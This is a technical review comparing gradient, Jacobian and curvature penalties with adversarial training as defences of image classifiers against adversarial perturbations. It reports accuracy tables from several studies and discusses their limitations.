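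Because the step is finite, the estimate penalises curvature as well as slope. Suppose the loss rises along d as 0.1t + 5t², where t is the distance from the picture. The exact slope at the picture is 0.1, so the exact penalty is 0.01. With h = 0.1, the estimated slope is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.36. Finlay and Oberman regard the penalty on curvature as an advantage, since a small gradient gives little protection if the loss soon bends upwards.

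It also makes the method more like adversarial training, because x + hd is the image that a very weak one-step attack would produce. With h = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the l1 version moves each pixel by about 0.46/255, far less than the usual budget. A strict definition of adversarial training would still include this method, but not exact double backpropagation, which never changes the image.

Finlay and Oberman attacked 1,000 test images with PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, the gradient-free Boundary Attack and an attack that searches along the decision boundary, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. This test is much stronger than FGSM, but it predates AutoAttack. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) under l-infinity attacks for ReLU networks. Both penalties use the l1 norm with λ = 1, and the finite-difference step is 0.1.

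| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 29.2 | 1.1 |
| Seven-step PGD, budget 2/255 | 93.8 | 83.2 | 46.1 |
| Seven-step PGD, budget 8/255 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 54.0 |
| Penalty, double backpropagation | 87.4 | 66.1 | 19.6 |
| Penalty, finite step | 91.0 | 81.5 | 41.3 |

The paper describes adversarial training as about five points more robust than the best penalty. At 8/255, that is the lead of the network adversarially trained for the smaller budget. The network adversarially trained for 8/255 leads the penalty by nearly 13 points, although its clean accuracy is seven points lower. Training with the penalty took less than half as long as training either of these networks.

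Accuracy depends strongly on the step size h. At 8/255, it was 30.1% with h = 0.01, 41.3% with h = 0.1, and 16.1% with h = 1. As h shrinks, the results should approach those of double backpropagation, but with h = 0.0001 clean accuracy fell to 60.3%, far below the 87.4% of the exact method. Some other difference, perhaps in rounding or in the scaling of the penalty, must therefore contribute.

Under l2, Finlay and Oberman report the average distance to the nearest adversarial example found. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.12 for the ordinary network, 0.81 for the l2 penalty with a finite step and λ = 1, and 0.74 for PGD training at 8/255. The penalty did better than PGD training on this measure, but the PGD training had targeted l-infinity, and the penalised network had lower clean accuracy, at 79.7%. With exact double backpropagation instead of a finite step, the same penalty reached only 0.15.

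The ImageNet experiments used ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, trained with only the squared l2 penalty. The table counts an image as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest scores, which is much easier than the usual requirement that the right class score highest.

| Training | Clean (%) | l-infinity, 2/255 (%) | l-infinity, 8/255 (%) | Average l2 distance |
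|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 9.8 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| l2 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 92.3 | 29.4 | 2.5 | 1.14 |
| l2 penalty, λ = 1 | 89.7 | 47.2 | 4.1 | 1.75 |

The penalty tripled the average l2 distance. A perturbation of length 1.75 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour picture changes each pixel value by about 1.2/255, so the protection is modest. Almost no protection was left against l-infinity attacks at 8/255. The l2 penalty does not match that attack, but the comparison has no adversarially trained network, so it is hard to say how much of the shortfall comes from the mismatch.

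Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture and returns the most common prediction, also gave a guarantee for the CIFAR-10 network with the l2 penalty. The smoothed network provably kept 37% accuracy under l2 perturbations of 0.5. A network trained on noisy pictures kept 43%, and one that combined noise with adversarial training kept 57%. The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier rather than the original one, but it doesn't depend on the strength of any attack, so gradient masking cannot explain the accuracy it certifies.

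### The 2024 result on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, returned to exact double backpropagation but used a newer architecture. Their main network was Swin-B, the base-size version of a transformer that divides a picture into patches and relates nearby patches to each other. They minimised

0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖g‖₁

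with ε = 4/255 and σ = 0.225. The network receives pixels divided by their standard deviation σ, so ε/σ is the budget on the network's own scale. The second term is thus 1.2 times the first-order loss increase under an l-infinity attack, for which l1 is the dual norm.

Training started from a normally trained network and ran for 100 epochs with standard image augmentation and no adversarial images. The adversarially trained baseline started from the same kind of network and used three PGD steps at 4/255, with a recipe that had given the best published ImageNet results. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last three columns show accuracy under l-infinity AutoAttack.

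| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| l1 gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Three-step PGD | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

The penalty trails adversarial training in robust accuracy by 0.42 points at 1/255, 1.18 points at 2/255 and 4.54 points at 4/255. It gives slightly higher clean accuracy and uses about 63% as much computation per batch. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues caution that the two smaller gaps might widen if the comparison network were also trained at the smaller budgets. Raising the weight of the penalty from 1.2 to 1.4 brought robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. Under 100-step PGD, the gap stayed below 10 points for every budget up to 32/255.

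One-step adversarial training, which also aims to save computation, did worse in the same setting. It collapsed after about 43 epochs, whereas the penalised network never did. At epoch 57, the adversarially trained network had 52% accuracy under FGSM but only 9.78% under 100-step PGD.

On CIFAR-10, a small residual network trained with the gradient penalty had 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, compared with 42.05% for adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 77.74% with the penalty and 69.81% with adversarial training. The latter is low for adversarial training, so the penalty's advantage on clean images may partly reflect a weak baseline.

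### Checks for masking, and the missing l2 tests

A method that shrinks the gradient might only disable gradient-based attacks, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several checks on the Swin-B network. Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's gradient-based parts raised its success rate by 0.02 points, and adding two further attacks raised it by 0.08 points. Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbation budget grew. Adversarial images made with PGD against the adversarially trained network left the penalised network with 63.59% accuracy, while PGD with access to the penalised network's own weights left it with 54%. The white-box attack was therefore stronger than the transfer attack, as expected if the network's gradients are still useful to an attacker.

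These results make severe gradient masking unlikely. Logit squeezing was broken only by attacks with thousands of restarts, and none of the checks here is comparable, but AutoAttack's targeted and gradient-free attacks address some of the same weakness. An attack designed for this defence would still be a useful addition.

The evaluation used only l-infinity budgets, so accuracy under an l2 budget is unknown. One check replaced the sign of the gradient with the gradient itself, as an l2 attack would, but kept the limit of 4/255 on each pixel. Accuracy was 65% under this attack, higher than under the ordinary PGD attack, as expected when the step doesn't suit the budget.

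The group measured the average l2 norm of the loss gradient on clean test images as 28.7 for the ordinary network and 0.31 for both the penalised and the adversarially trained one. This indirectly suggests that, to first order, the two defended networks are about equally hard to attack with a small l2 perturbation. The first-order estimate fails for large perturbations, so the measurements are of little use there.

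### Why smooth activations matter

Earlier penalties had nearly the same formula, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced the improvement over them to the activation function. ReLU has a kink at zero, whereas GELU and SiLU, which are common in newer networks, are smooth. To isolate the effect, they took a trained ResNet-50, replaced its ReLUs with GELU or SiLU, and fine-tuned each version for three epochs to recover its accuracy. They then trained every version for 50 epochs with either the penalty or three-step PGD. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with AutoAttack at an l-infinity budget of 4/255.

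| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, AutoAttack | PGD training, clean | PGD training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Replacing ReLU with GELU gained 23 points for the gradient penalty and one point for adversarial training. To see why, suppose a unit outputs a · ReLU(wx + b). Its slope with respect to x is aw when wx + b is positive and zero otherwise. Training could remove the slope by lowering b until the unit switches off. But a small change in b leaves the slope unchanged, so the derivative of the slope with respect to b is zero, and double backpropagation provides no signal for changing b. With GELU, the slope varies gradually with b, so the derivative indicates which direction to change b. PGD training doesn't differentiate the slope, so ReLU's kink has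 little effect on it.

Finlay and Oberman's results with ReLU fit this account. Exact double backpropagation with the l2 penalty reduced the average gradient norm of their CIFAR-10 network only from 3.05 without any defence to 2.75, measured on a loss based on the margin between classes. Using a finite step instead reduced it to 0.35. A finite step can carry some units past their kinks, so the penalty then includes the change in slope. This probably explains part of the difference between the two versions, together with the curvature that the finite step captures.

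Smooth activations are not strictly necessary for a gradient penalty. The ResNet-50 comparison used the same penalty weight for every activation, and the ReLU network could not train properly at that strength. A weaker penalty might have kept more of its clean accuracy, though probably with little robustness. Adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight, and a very low initial learning rate were essential. Without them, accuracy crashed even in smooth networks, because the gradient's size changes drastically early in training.

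The direction of the gradient also seems to matter. In the robust Swin-B networks, the gradient is largest along the edges of objects, while in the ordinary network it is larger in flat regions. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another network to align the gradient of a class's logit with a map of the picture's edges, without penalising the gradient's size. This network had 76.80% accuracy on clean pictures and 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255, well below the result with the norm penalty but far above the zero accuracy of ordinary training. Two similar penalties gave no robustness. Training to align the loss gradient with the edges did not converge. When the penalty used the absolute values of the class gradient, the network satisfied it with a gradient that matched the edges in size but flipped its sign rapidly across the picture.

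### What a first-order penalty misses

The gap between the penalty and adversarial training probably grows at larger budgets because the loss of the penalised network changes more sharply away from the clean pictures. At the clean pictures, the average gradients of the two Swin-B networks have the same l2 norm, and the average largest curvature of the loss is 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training. Along the path of a five-step attack, the gradient and the curvature rise faster in the penalised network, and its loss ends up higher. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that this network overfits to the clean pictures, where the penalty applies.

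Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, had already worked out how curvature limits robustness. The curvature of the loss is given by its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and let c be the loss increase needed to change the label. If the loss is locally quadratic, the l2 distance to the nearest adversarial example is at least

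(‖g‖₂/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖₂²) − 1)

For c = 1 and a gradient norm of 1, this bound is close to 1 when ν is near zero, 0.5 when ν is 4 and 0.2 when ν is 40. If a penalty shrinks the gradient almost to zero but leaves ν at 40, the bound rises only to about √(2c/ν) = 0.22, so even removing the gradient entirely gains almost nothing in a sharply curved region.

The bound is exact if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.43 after ordinary training and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore also tends to move along the direction of greatest curvature.

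### Curvature regularisation

The method that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived from this analysis, CURE, penalises curvature directly. The natural penalty is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian. On CIFAR-10 the Hessian has 3,072 rows and columns, which makes it too expensive to compute for every picture. The sum equals the average of ‖Hz‖₂² over random directions z with standard normal entries, though, and the product Hz needs only two gradients:

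Hz ≈ (g(x + hz) − g(x)) / h

Most eigenvalues are small, so a random direction usually has low curvature. CURE instead chooses a direction that tends to have high curvature. *The Dark Side* (2022), a study of security in machine learning for chip design, gives the final penalty as ‖g(x + hz) − g(x)‖₂², with z along the loss gradient. The penalty is small if the gradient barely changes over a short step in the direction an attacker would take. The step has to be finite because the logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so their exact second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

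On CIFAR-10, under 20-step PGD with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 kept 36.3% accuracy when trained with CURE and 43.7% when adversarially trained. A wider network kept 41.4% with CURE and 45.8% with adversarial training, though AutoAttack later lowered the CURE figure to 38.5%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe CURE as on par with adversarial training, which is generous given gaps of 7.4 and 4.4 points. But the gain is still large for a penalty that doesn't target the size of the gradient, and it supports their claim that lower curvature is a cause of robustness rather than a by-product of adversarial training. The support isn't conclusive, because a network can also reduce the difference between two gradients by shrinking both.

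The distance bound is for l2, but these accuracies were measured under l-infinity attacks, where curvature matters more at the usual budgets. A plain gradient penalty should therefore lose less under the usual l2 budget, but a direct comparison would require testing CURE and a gradient penalty on the same architecture with strong attacks in both norms.

### Work since 2024

Independent replications of the ImageNet result are hard to find, and the same group ran the CIFAR-10 check. Two papers from 2026 are relevant to parts of the result.

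Johnson and Rim dispute the premise behind all these penalties that a defence without an inner search must differentiate the loss with respect to the pixels. Their linear expansion needs only extra forward passes, so it would avoid the second derivatives that make double backpropagation difficult with ReLU. So far the evidence covers small l2 perturbations on MNIST, where a gradient penalty with smooth activations would be the natural comparison.

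Yu and colleagues tested how sharply an activation function should bend, using a family of functions with adjustable curvature. They measured accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Across two architectures and three kinds of adversarial training, robustness was highest when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. That derivative is 0.5 for SiLU and about 0.8 for GELU, so the best functions bend considerably more sharply than the ones that made the gradient penalty work. The range may not carry over, because training updates depend on the activation's second derivative under a gradient penalty but not under adversarial training. Each setting also had only one training run. Still, GELU and SiLU were simply the standard smooth choices in 2024, and a sharper smooth function might suit the penalty better.

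## Penalising the Jacobian of the outputs

The loss gradient can be small because the network is confident. A Jacobian penalty acts directly on the outputs and covers every class, not only the labelled one. The Jacobian J has one row per class and one column per pixel value, so it is 10 × 3,072 on CIFAR-10. Row k, written Jₖ, is the gradient of output k with respect to the pixels. The studies below use logits as the outputs.

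In this notation, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

g = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) Jₖ

where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The weights pₖ − yₖ shrink as the network becomes more confident in the correct class. Consider a picture with three pixels and two classes, where the first class is correct and the rows are

J₁ = (2, −2, 1) and J₂ = (−2, 1, −2)

If the correct logit leads by 1, p₂ is 0.27 and g is 0.27 · (J₂ − J₁), which has an l2 norm of 1.57. If larger biases raise the lead to 5, the Jacobian stays the same but the norm of g falls to 0.04. The gradient is then 40 times smaller, although the distance to the boundary has grown only fivefold to first order.

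The size of the Jacobian is not a measure of robustness by itself either, since rescaling the logits changes it without moving the boundary. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, show what does matter. To first order, the l2 distance to the nearest adversarial example is at least

min over k ≠ y of (z_y − zₖ) / (√2 · ‖J‖_F)

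where ‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm. In the example it is √18, or 4.24, so a lead of 1 gives a bound of 0.167, close to the first-order distance of 0.171. A smaller Jacobian helps only if the lead shrinks by a smaller factor. The cross-entropy term in the training loss rewards a large lead, which is why the penalty can work in combination with it.

### Which norm bounds which attack

The induced p-to-q norm of J is the largest possible value of ‖Jδ‖_q / ‖δ‖_p. To first order, an attacker with an lp budget of ε can change the logits by an lq distance of at most ε times this norm. The table gives the most useful cases and their values for the example.

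| Norm of J | How to compute it | What it bounds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-to-two (spectral) | Largest singular value | l2 size of the logit change, l2 attack | 4.12 |
| Two-to-infinity | Largest l2 norm of a row | Change in any one logit, l2 attack | 3 |
| Infinity-to-infinity | Largest l1 norm of a row | Change in any one logit, l-infinity attack | 5 |
| One-to-two | Largest l2 norm of a column | l2 size of the logit change, l1 attack | 2.83 |
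| Frobenius | Root of the summed squares | Same as spectral, but looser | 4.24 |
| Entrywise l1 | Sum of absolute entries | Summed change in all logits, l-infinity attack | 10 |

The Frobenius norm of the Jacobian is never smaller than the spectral norm and, with ten classes, at most √10 times as large, so it is a good measure of sensitivity to l2 attacks. It is a much weaker measure of sensitivity to l-infinity attacks, because on CIFAR-10 the entrywise l1 norm can be anywhere from 1 to √(10 × 3072), or about 175, times the Frobenius norm.

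Wu and Li turn these norms into bounds on the loss. The weights pₖ − yₖ form a vector with an l2 norm of at most √2 and no entry larger than 1. The dual-norm rule then gives, to first order,

- l2 attack: loss increase ≤ ε‖g‖₂ ≤ √2 · ε‖J‖_F
- l-infinity attack: loss increase ≤ ε‖g‖₁ ≤ ε · Σ |Jₖᵢ|

For l2, Wu and Li replace the right-hand side with the larger but smoother ε/2 + ε‖J‖_F², so that training can penalise the squared norm. With a budget of 0.1 and a lead of 1, the first-order loss increase in the example is 0.16 under l2 and 0.27 under l-infinity, and the unsquared bounds are 0.60 and 1.0. With a lead of 5, the l-infinity increase drops to 0.007 but the bound stays at 1.0, because the bounds do not depend on confidence. Wu and Li note that these penalties may be too strong, and they scale them down. The scaled loss is no longer guaranteed to exceed the worst-case loss, though in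 their experiments it still exceeded the loss under PGD.

Those experiments used a five-layer network and only 1,000 MNIST training images. Under 20-step PGD with an l2 budget of 0.5, the Frobenius penalty raised test accuracy from 69.2% to 87.6%. With an l-infinity budget of 0.03, the entrywise l1 penalty raised it from 70.3% to 88.7%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 89.5% to about 93%. The l2 budget is a quarter of the usual one for MNIST and the l-infinity budget is a tenth, and the experiments include no adversarially trained network for comparison. Wu and Li tested each penalty only against attacks in its matching norm, so the results don't show whether matching the penalty to the attack matters.

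They also prove a limit on how much worse the penalised loss can be on new pictures than on the training pictures. The limit shrinks as the Jacobian does, but grows with the square root of the number of weights per training picture. Their network has about 109,000 weights. With a Jacobian norm of 76.7, a single term of the limit exceeds 10,000, while the loss is of order one. The theorem therefore supports the direction of the effect but does not guarantee anything about these networks.

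Induced norms also link Jacobian penalties to adversarial training. Suppose the attack on each training picture maximises the lq distance between the clean and attacked logits within an lp budget of ε. If the network is linear within the budget, this distance is ‖Jδ‖_q, and its maximum is ε times the p-to-q norm of J. Training to reduce the distance then has the same effect as penalising the norm. Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, cite a theorem by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2020) that formally connects adversarial training with penalties on these norms. The result is the title of the 2020 paper, *Adversarial training is a form of data-dependent operator norm regularization*. "Operator norm" is another name for an induced norm, and it depends on the data because each picture has its own Jacobian.

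### Estimating the norm from random projections

Backpropagation computes the gradient of one number at a time, so an exact Jacobian needs one backward pass per class. This is practical for ten classes but not for ImageNet's 1,000. Hoffman and colleagues instead estimate the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm from a random combination of the logits. For C classes, their algorithm works as follows.

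1. Run the network on a batch of clean pictures to get the logits z.
2. For each picture, draw C random numbers from a standard normal distribution and scale them to a vector v of length 1.
3. Compute the single number v · z and run backpropagation from it to the pixels. The result is the combination of rows Σₖ vₖJₖ.
4. Multiply the squared length of this combination by C. This is the estimate of ‖J‖_F² for the picture.
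5. Average the estimates over the batch, multiply by λ/2, add the result to the loss, and run backpropagation to the weights.

The factor C is necessary because a random unit vector captures, on average, only 1/C of the total. (One printed formula in the paper omits it, but the algorithm includes it.)

In the two-class example, the true value is 18. The vector v = (0.6, 0.8) gives the combination (−0.4, −0.4, −1.0), whose squared length is 1.32, so the estimate is 2.64. The perpendicular vector (0.8, −0.6) gives (2.8, −2.2, 2.0), whose squared length is 16.68, so the estimate is 33.36. Each estimate is far off, but their average is 18 because the two perpendicular directions together span the output space.

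A single random projection therefore gives a noisy estimate. Hoffman and colleagues prove that its variance is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2) times the square of the true value. With ten classes, the standard deviation can be as large as 1.22 times the true value. Averaging over a batch of 100 pictures reduces the error to about 12%, if the errors are independent. On MNIST, training with one projection gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as training with the exact penalty. Varga and colleagues had proposed the same estimate in 2017, to improve accuracy on clean data.

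Training with the penalty took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training for a small network on MNIST, and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the penalty reduced the Jacobian's average Frobenius norm on test pictures from 32.9 to 1.1 and left clean accuracy at 99.0%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the norm of a small convolutional network from 115.1 to 4.0, and clean accuracy fell from 76.8% to 75.4%. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 80.7% but increased the norm to 184.2, so better accuracy on new pictures does not imply lower sensitivity to the pixels.

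### Adding the penalty after ordinary training

Jakubovitz and Giryes first train a network normally and then continue training with the Frobenius penalty. This method works on existing networks and limits the extra computation to the second phase. It also worked slightly better on MNIST than using the penalty from the start. They compared their method with a loss-gradient penalty, adversarial training, and a cross-Lipschitz penalty, which sums ‖Jₖ − Jⱼ‖₂² over all pairs of classes.

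The table shows clean accuracy (%) and the average l2 size of the perturbation DeepFool needed, as a percentage of the picture's l2 norm.

| Training | MNIST clean | MNIST DeepFool | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 DeepFool | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.08 | 20.67 | 88.79 | 1.21 | 59.64 | 0.61 |
| Adversarial training | 99.03 | 22.38 | 88.88 | 1.23 | 60.67 | 1.23 |
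| Loss-gradient penalty | 99.25 | 23.43 | 88.56 | 1.43 | 62.55 | 0.76 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.64 | 29.03 | 88.91 | 2.08 | – | – |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44 | 34.24 | 89.16 | 3.42 | 59.20 | 1.55 |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 98.00 | 36.29 | 88.49 | 6.03 | 60.38 | 3.34 |

The Jacobian penalty alone gives larger distances than adversarial training alone on all three datasets. For an MNIST picture with a norm of 9.2, the distance rises from about 1.9 with ordinary training to about 3.2 with the penalty. On CIFAR-10, the penalty nearly triples the distance without lowering clean accuracy.

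The comparison with adversarial training is not a fair test, however, because the baseline barely helps. On CIFAR-10 it increases the average distance only from 1.21% to 1.23%. Jakubovitz and Giryes put DeepFool examples into the training batches, and on MNIST a larger share of them made the network less robust. With half the batch perturbed, the distance was 18.74%, below that of the undefended network. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, so its examples may be too close to the boundary to push it far. PGD training uses the whole perturbation budget. We can conclude only that the penalty increases DeepFool distances and combines well with this form of adversarial training.

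A stronger penalty eventually stops helping. On MNIST, the distance peaked at λ = 0.1 and fell slightly to 33.48% at λ = 1, where clean accuracy had dropped to 95.24%. On CIFAR-10, it rose to 4.83% at λ = 2 and then fell to 4.60% at λ = 5. Based on the distance bound, the reason may be that a very strong penalty can shrink the correct logit's lead over the others as fast as it shrinks the Jacobian.

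The cross-Lipschitz penalty's worse performance is surprising. Only differences between logits affect the label, but the Frobenius norm also penalises changes that raise all the logits equally. The cross-Lipschitz penalty does not, so in principle it wastes less of the network's capacity. Jakubovitz and Giryes don't explain the gap, which may depend on how they chose the strength of each penalty. They left the cross-Lipschitz penalty out of the CIFAR-100 comparison because 100 classes form 4,950 pairs, which made the run time unreasonable.

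Under FGSM, the Jacobian penalty gave higher accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than the other three methods, but Jakubovitz and Giryes present these results only as curves over a range of l-infinity budgets. Results were mixed under JSMA (Jacobian-based saliency map attack), which changes the single most influential pixel in each round and tries to change few pixels overall, an l0 limit. The Jacobian penalty did best on CIFAR-10 with 200 rounds, but the loss-gradient penalty did better than it on MNIST with 80 rounds.

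They attribute this to the mismatch of norms. Changing n pixels by A each gives an l2 size of √n · |A|, so a defence that increases the l2 distance can force the attacker to use a larger A but not a larger n. This fits MNIST, where an attacker can change a pixel from black to white. It doesn't explain why the loss-gradient penalty, which also uses the l2 norm, did better on MNIST, or why the Jacobian penalty did best on CIFAR-10.

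Jakubovitz and Giryes also argue that the penalty makes decision boundaries less curved. They approximate the second derivatives of each logit by products of its first derivatives. This approximation is doubtful for their ReLU networks, whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

### How strong the attacks were

Hoffman and colleagues used PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which are better tests than FGSM and DeepFool. They report that on MNIST the Jacobian penalty alone outperformed adversarial training under both attacks, but they again show curves without exact figures. On CIFAR-10, the penalty improved robustness under Carlini–Wagner, but the PGD results were mixed at large perturbations when they combined the penalty with adversarial training. Across their experiments, they could typically double the distance needed to fool a network with little loss of clean accuracy.

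Their adversarial training was weak too. It used single FGSM steps with a random size of at most 0.01, or about 2.5/255. The usual l-infinity budget for training on MNIST is 0.3, thirty times as large, and their own PGD attack on MNIST could change each pixel by up to 32/255. They also did not tune the Carlini–Wagner attack, which failed to fool some ResNet-18 networks on some CIFAR-10 images at any distance. Those curves therefore overstate the distance to the boundary.

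They also tried the penalty on ImageNet, with a single ResNet-18 for each penalty strength. It improved robustness to both attacks but not to random noise. They call these results preliminary.

By present standards, FGSM, JSMA and DeepFool are weak tests, and an untuned Carlini–Wagner attack is not much better. The best check on the Frobenius penalty is Gomes's AutoAttack test, in which networks trained with the penalty kept far less accuracy under l-infinity attacks than PGD-trained networks did. None of these studies ran AutoAttack on a Jacobian-penalised network under l2, the norm for which the Frobenius penalty should work best.

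The penalty also acts only at the training pictures, while an attacker moves away from them. Jakubovitz and Giryes measured the Jacobian's average Frobenius norm on clean MNIST pictures and on the same pictures after DeepFool. It rose by 75% in the penalised network, from 0.0315 to 0.055, compared with 34% in the undefended one. The penalised network's norm was still much smaller in both cases, but its relative advantage shrank near the decision boundary. The loss-gradient penalty on ImageNet showed a similar pattern.

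### Comparing four norms

Tsyganov and colleagues tested whether penalising a different norm of the Jacobian would work better than penalising the Frobenius norm. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 64 by 64 pixel images, and penalised the squared Frobenius, spectral, infinity or two-to-infinity norm. They then attacked the networks with FGSM and two-step PGD at a budget of 2/255 and averaged the results over three runs.

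On TinyImageNet, accuracy under PGD was 20.2% without a penalty, 20.7% with the Frobenius penalty, 20.0% with spectral, 19.7% with infinity and 23.4% with two-to-infinity. On CIFAR-100, it was 11.7% without a penalty, 13.3% with Frobenius and 14.5% with two-to-infinity. The Frobenius and spectral penalties slightly lowered accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed between 75.5% and 75.8% for the ordinary network and the three older penalties, which suggests that the penalties were mild.

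The two-to-infinity penalty did best, but the reason is unclear. Tsyganov and colleagues write the Jacobian with pixels as rows, so their two-to-infinity norm is the one-to-two norm of the matrix used here. This norm measures the largest effect that any single pixel has on the logits. It matches an l1 attacker who puts the whole budget into one pixel, but the attacks in the experiment changed every pixel. If their infinity-norm penalty uses the same transposed matrix, it also matches an l1 attacker, and the comparison includes no penalty matched to its l-infinity attacks.

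The estimation method is another complication. Earlier work used a power method, which multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose in turn and keeps the largest response, but this can get stuck when estimating the two-to-infinity norm. On a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, it returns 1 instead of 2 with a probability of about 0.295. Tsyganov and colleagues instead use vectors of random signs to estimate the squared length of every row, then compute the exact length of the row with the highest estimate.

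The new estimate becomes exact if it uses enough random vectors. On random matrices with 5,000 rows and a clear gap between the longest row and the next, it needed about 400 iterations. During training it used only five Jacobian products per update, one of them to compute the exact length. The penalty therefore probably fell more often on another influential pixel than on the most influential one. That may work as well or better, but it makes it unclear whether the gain comes from the two-to-infinity norm.

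A gain of about three points is too small to show which norm is best when the attack has two steps and a quarter of the usual budget, and there is no adversarially trained baseline. A useful test would include the entrywise l1 norm, which Wu and Li match to l-infinity attacks, and use AutoAttack with more than one norm.

### Finding sensitive directions without input derivatives

All of these penalties differentiate the network with respect to its pixels. Johnson and Rim read the sensitive directions from the forward pass instead. Their method starts from the fact that ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2 and replaces the absolute value with a reflection. If v is the vector z − |z| scaled to length 1, then

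ReLU(z) = z − v(v · z)

Suppose a layer produces z = (3, −4, −3). Then z − |z| is (0, −8, −6), v is (0, −0.8, −0.6), and v · z is 5. Subtracting 5v from z gives (3, 0, 0), which is the ReLU output. Removing the component of z along the single direction v zeroes every negative unit, however many there are.

Applying this to every hidden layer turns the network into a linear part that is the same for all pictures and a correction that depends on the picture. Both parts also contain constants. In a network with L layers, the correction responds to at most L − 1 directions in pixel space. For layer ℓ, the direction is W₁ᵀ ⋯ Wℓᵀvℓ, where the W's are the weight matrices up to that layer. The algorithm computes these directions at each forward pass and penalises the network's response along them. Johnson and Rim call the method adversarial training because the directions replace an attack, but training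 never searches for a worst-case picture.

Such a small number of directions could easily miss the ones an attacker uses, so they checked whether this happened on MNIST. Removing the part of each adversarial perturbation that lay along these directions reduced the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, whereas removing the part along the same number of random directions reduced it only to 25.42%.

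The penalty takes as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. Johnson and Rim evaluate the networks with AutoAttack, a stronger test than most of the Jacobian studies used. The penalised network matches three-step PGD training only up to an l2 budget of about 0.18 for a typical digit. Johnson and Rim argue that small budgets are the relevant ones because larger perturbations become visible, and they make no claim beyond MNIST.

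Johnson and Rim also report results for l-infinity, but they claim parity with PGD training only for l2. Even complete robustness to l2 perturbations of 0.18 would guarantee robustness to l-infinity perturbations only up to 0.18/28, or about 1.6/255. The usual l-infinity budget on MNIST is 0.3, nearly 50 times as large.

### Limiting every layer

A small Jacobian at the training pictures does not guarantee a small Jacobian at the points between a test picture and the decision boundary, but limits on the individual layers can bound the network's sensitivity everywhere. A function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if it never increases the distance between two inputs. Under l2, this is true of a linear layer if the spectral norm of its weight matrix is at most 1, and it is always true of ReLU. If it is true of every layer, it is true of the whole network, so an l2 perturbation of size ε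 changes the logits by at most ε in l2. The correct logit's lead over any other logit then changes by at most √2 · ε. If the correct logit leads every other logit by more than 0.71, no l2 perturbation of size up to 0.5 can change the classification.

Parseval networks, which Cissé and colleagues introduced in 2017, limit each layer in this way. Johnson and Rim place them in a line of certified designs that also includes spectral normalisation, which controls each matrix's spectral norm, and orthogonal convolutions, which preserve l2 distances. Some recent designs extend the approach to the activation function by replacing ReLU with trained reflections. Their guarantee is for l2, so at the usual l2 budget it covers only l-infinity perturbations much smaller than usual.

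The product of the layers' norms can be far larger than the norm of the network, which is the weakness of the approach. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 2 and 0.5, and the next multiplies them by 0.5 and 2. Each layer has a spectral norm of 2, so the product bound is 4, but together the layers leave every input unchanged and have a norm of 1. The product bound is exact only if the direction that each layer stretches most is also the one that the next layer stretches most, which generally isn't the case in trained networks. Limiting every layer's norm to 1 would rule out this harmless pair, and Johnson and Rim argue that such networks lose flexibility they could keep while still being robust.

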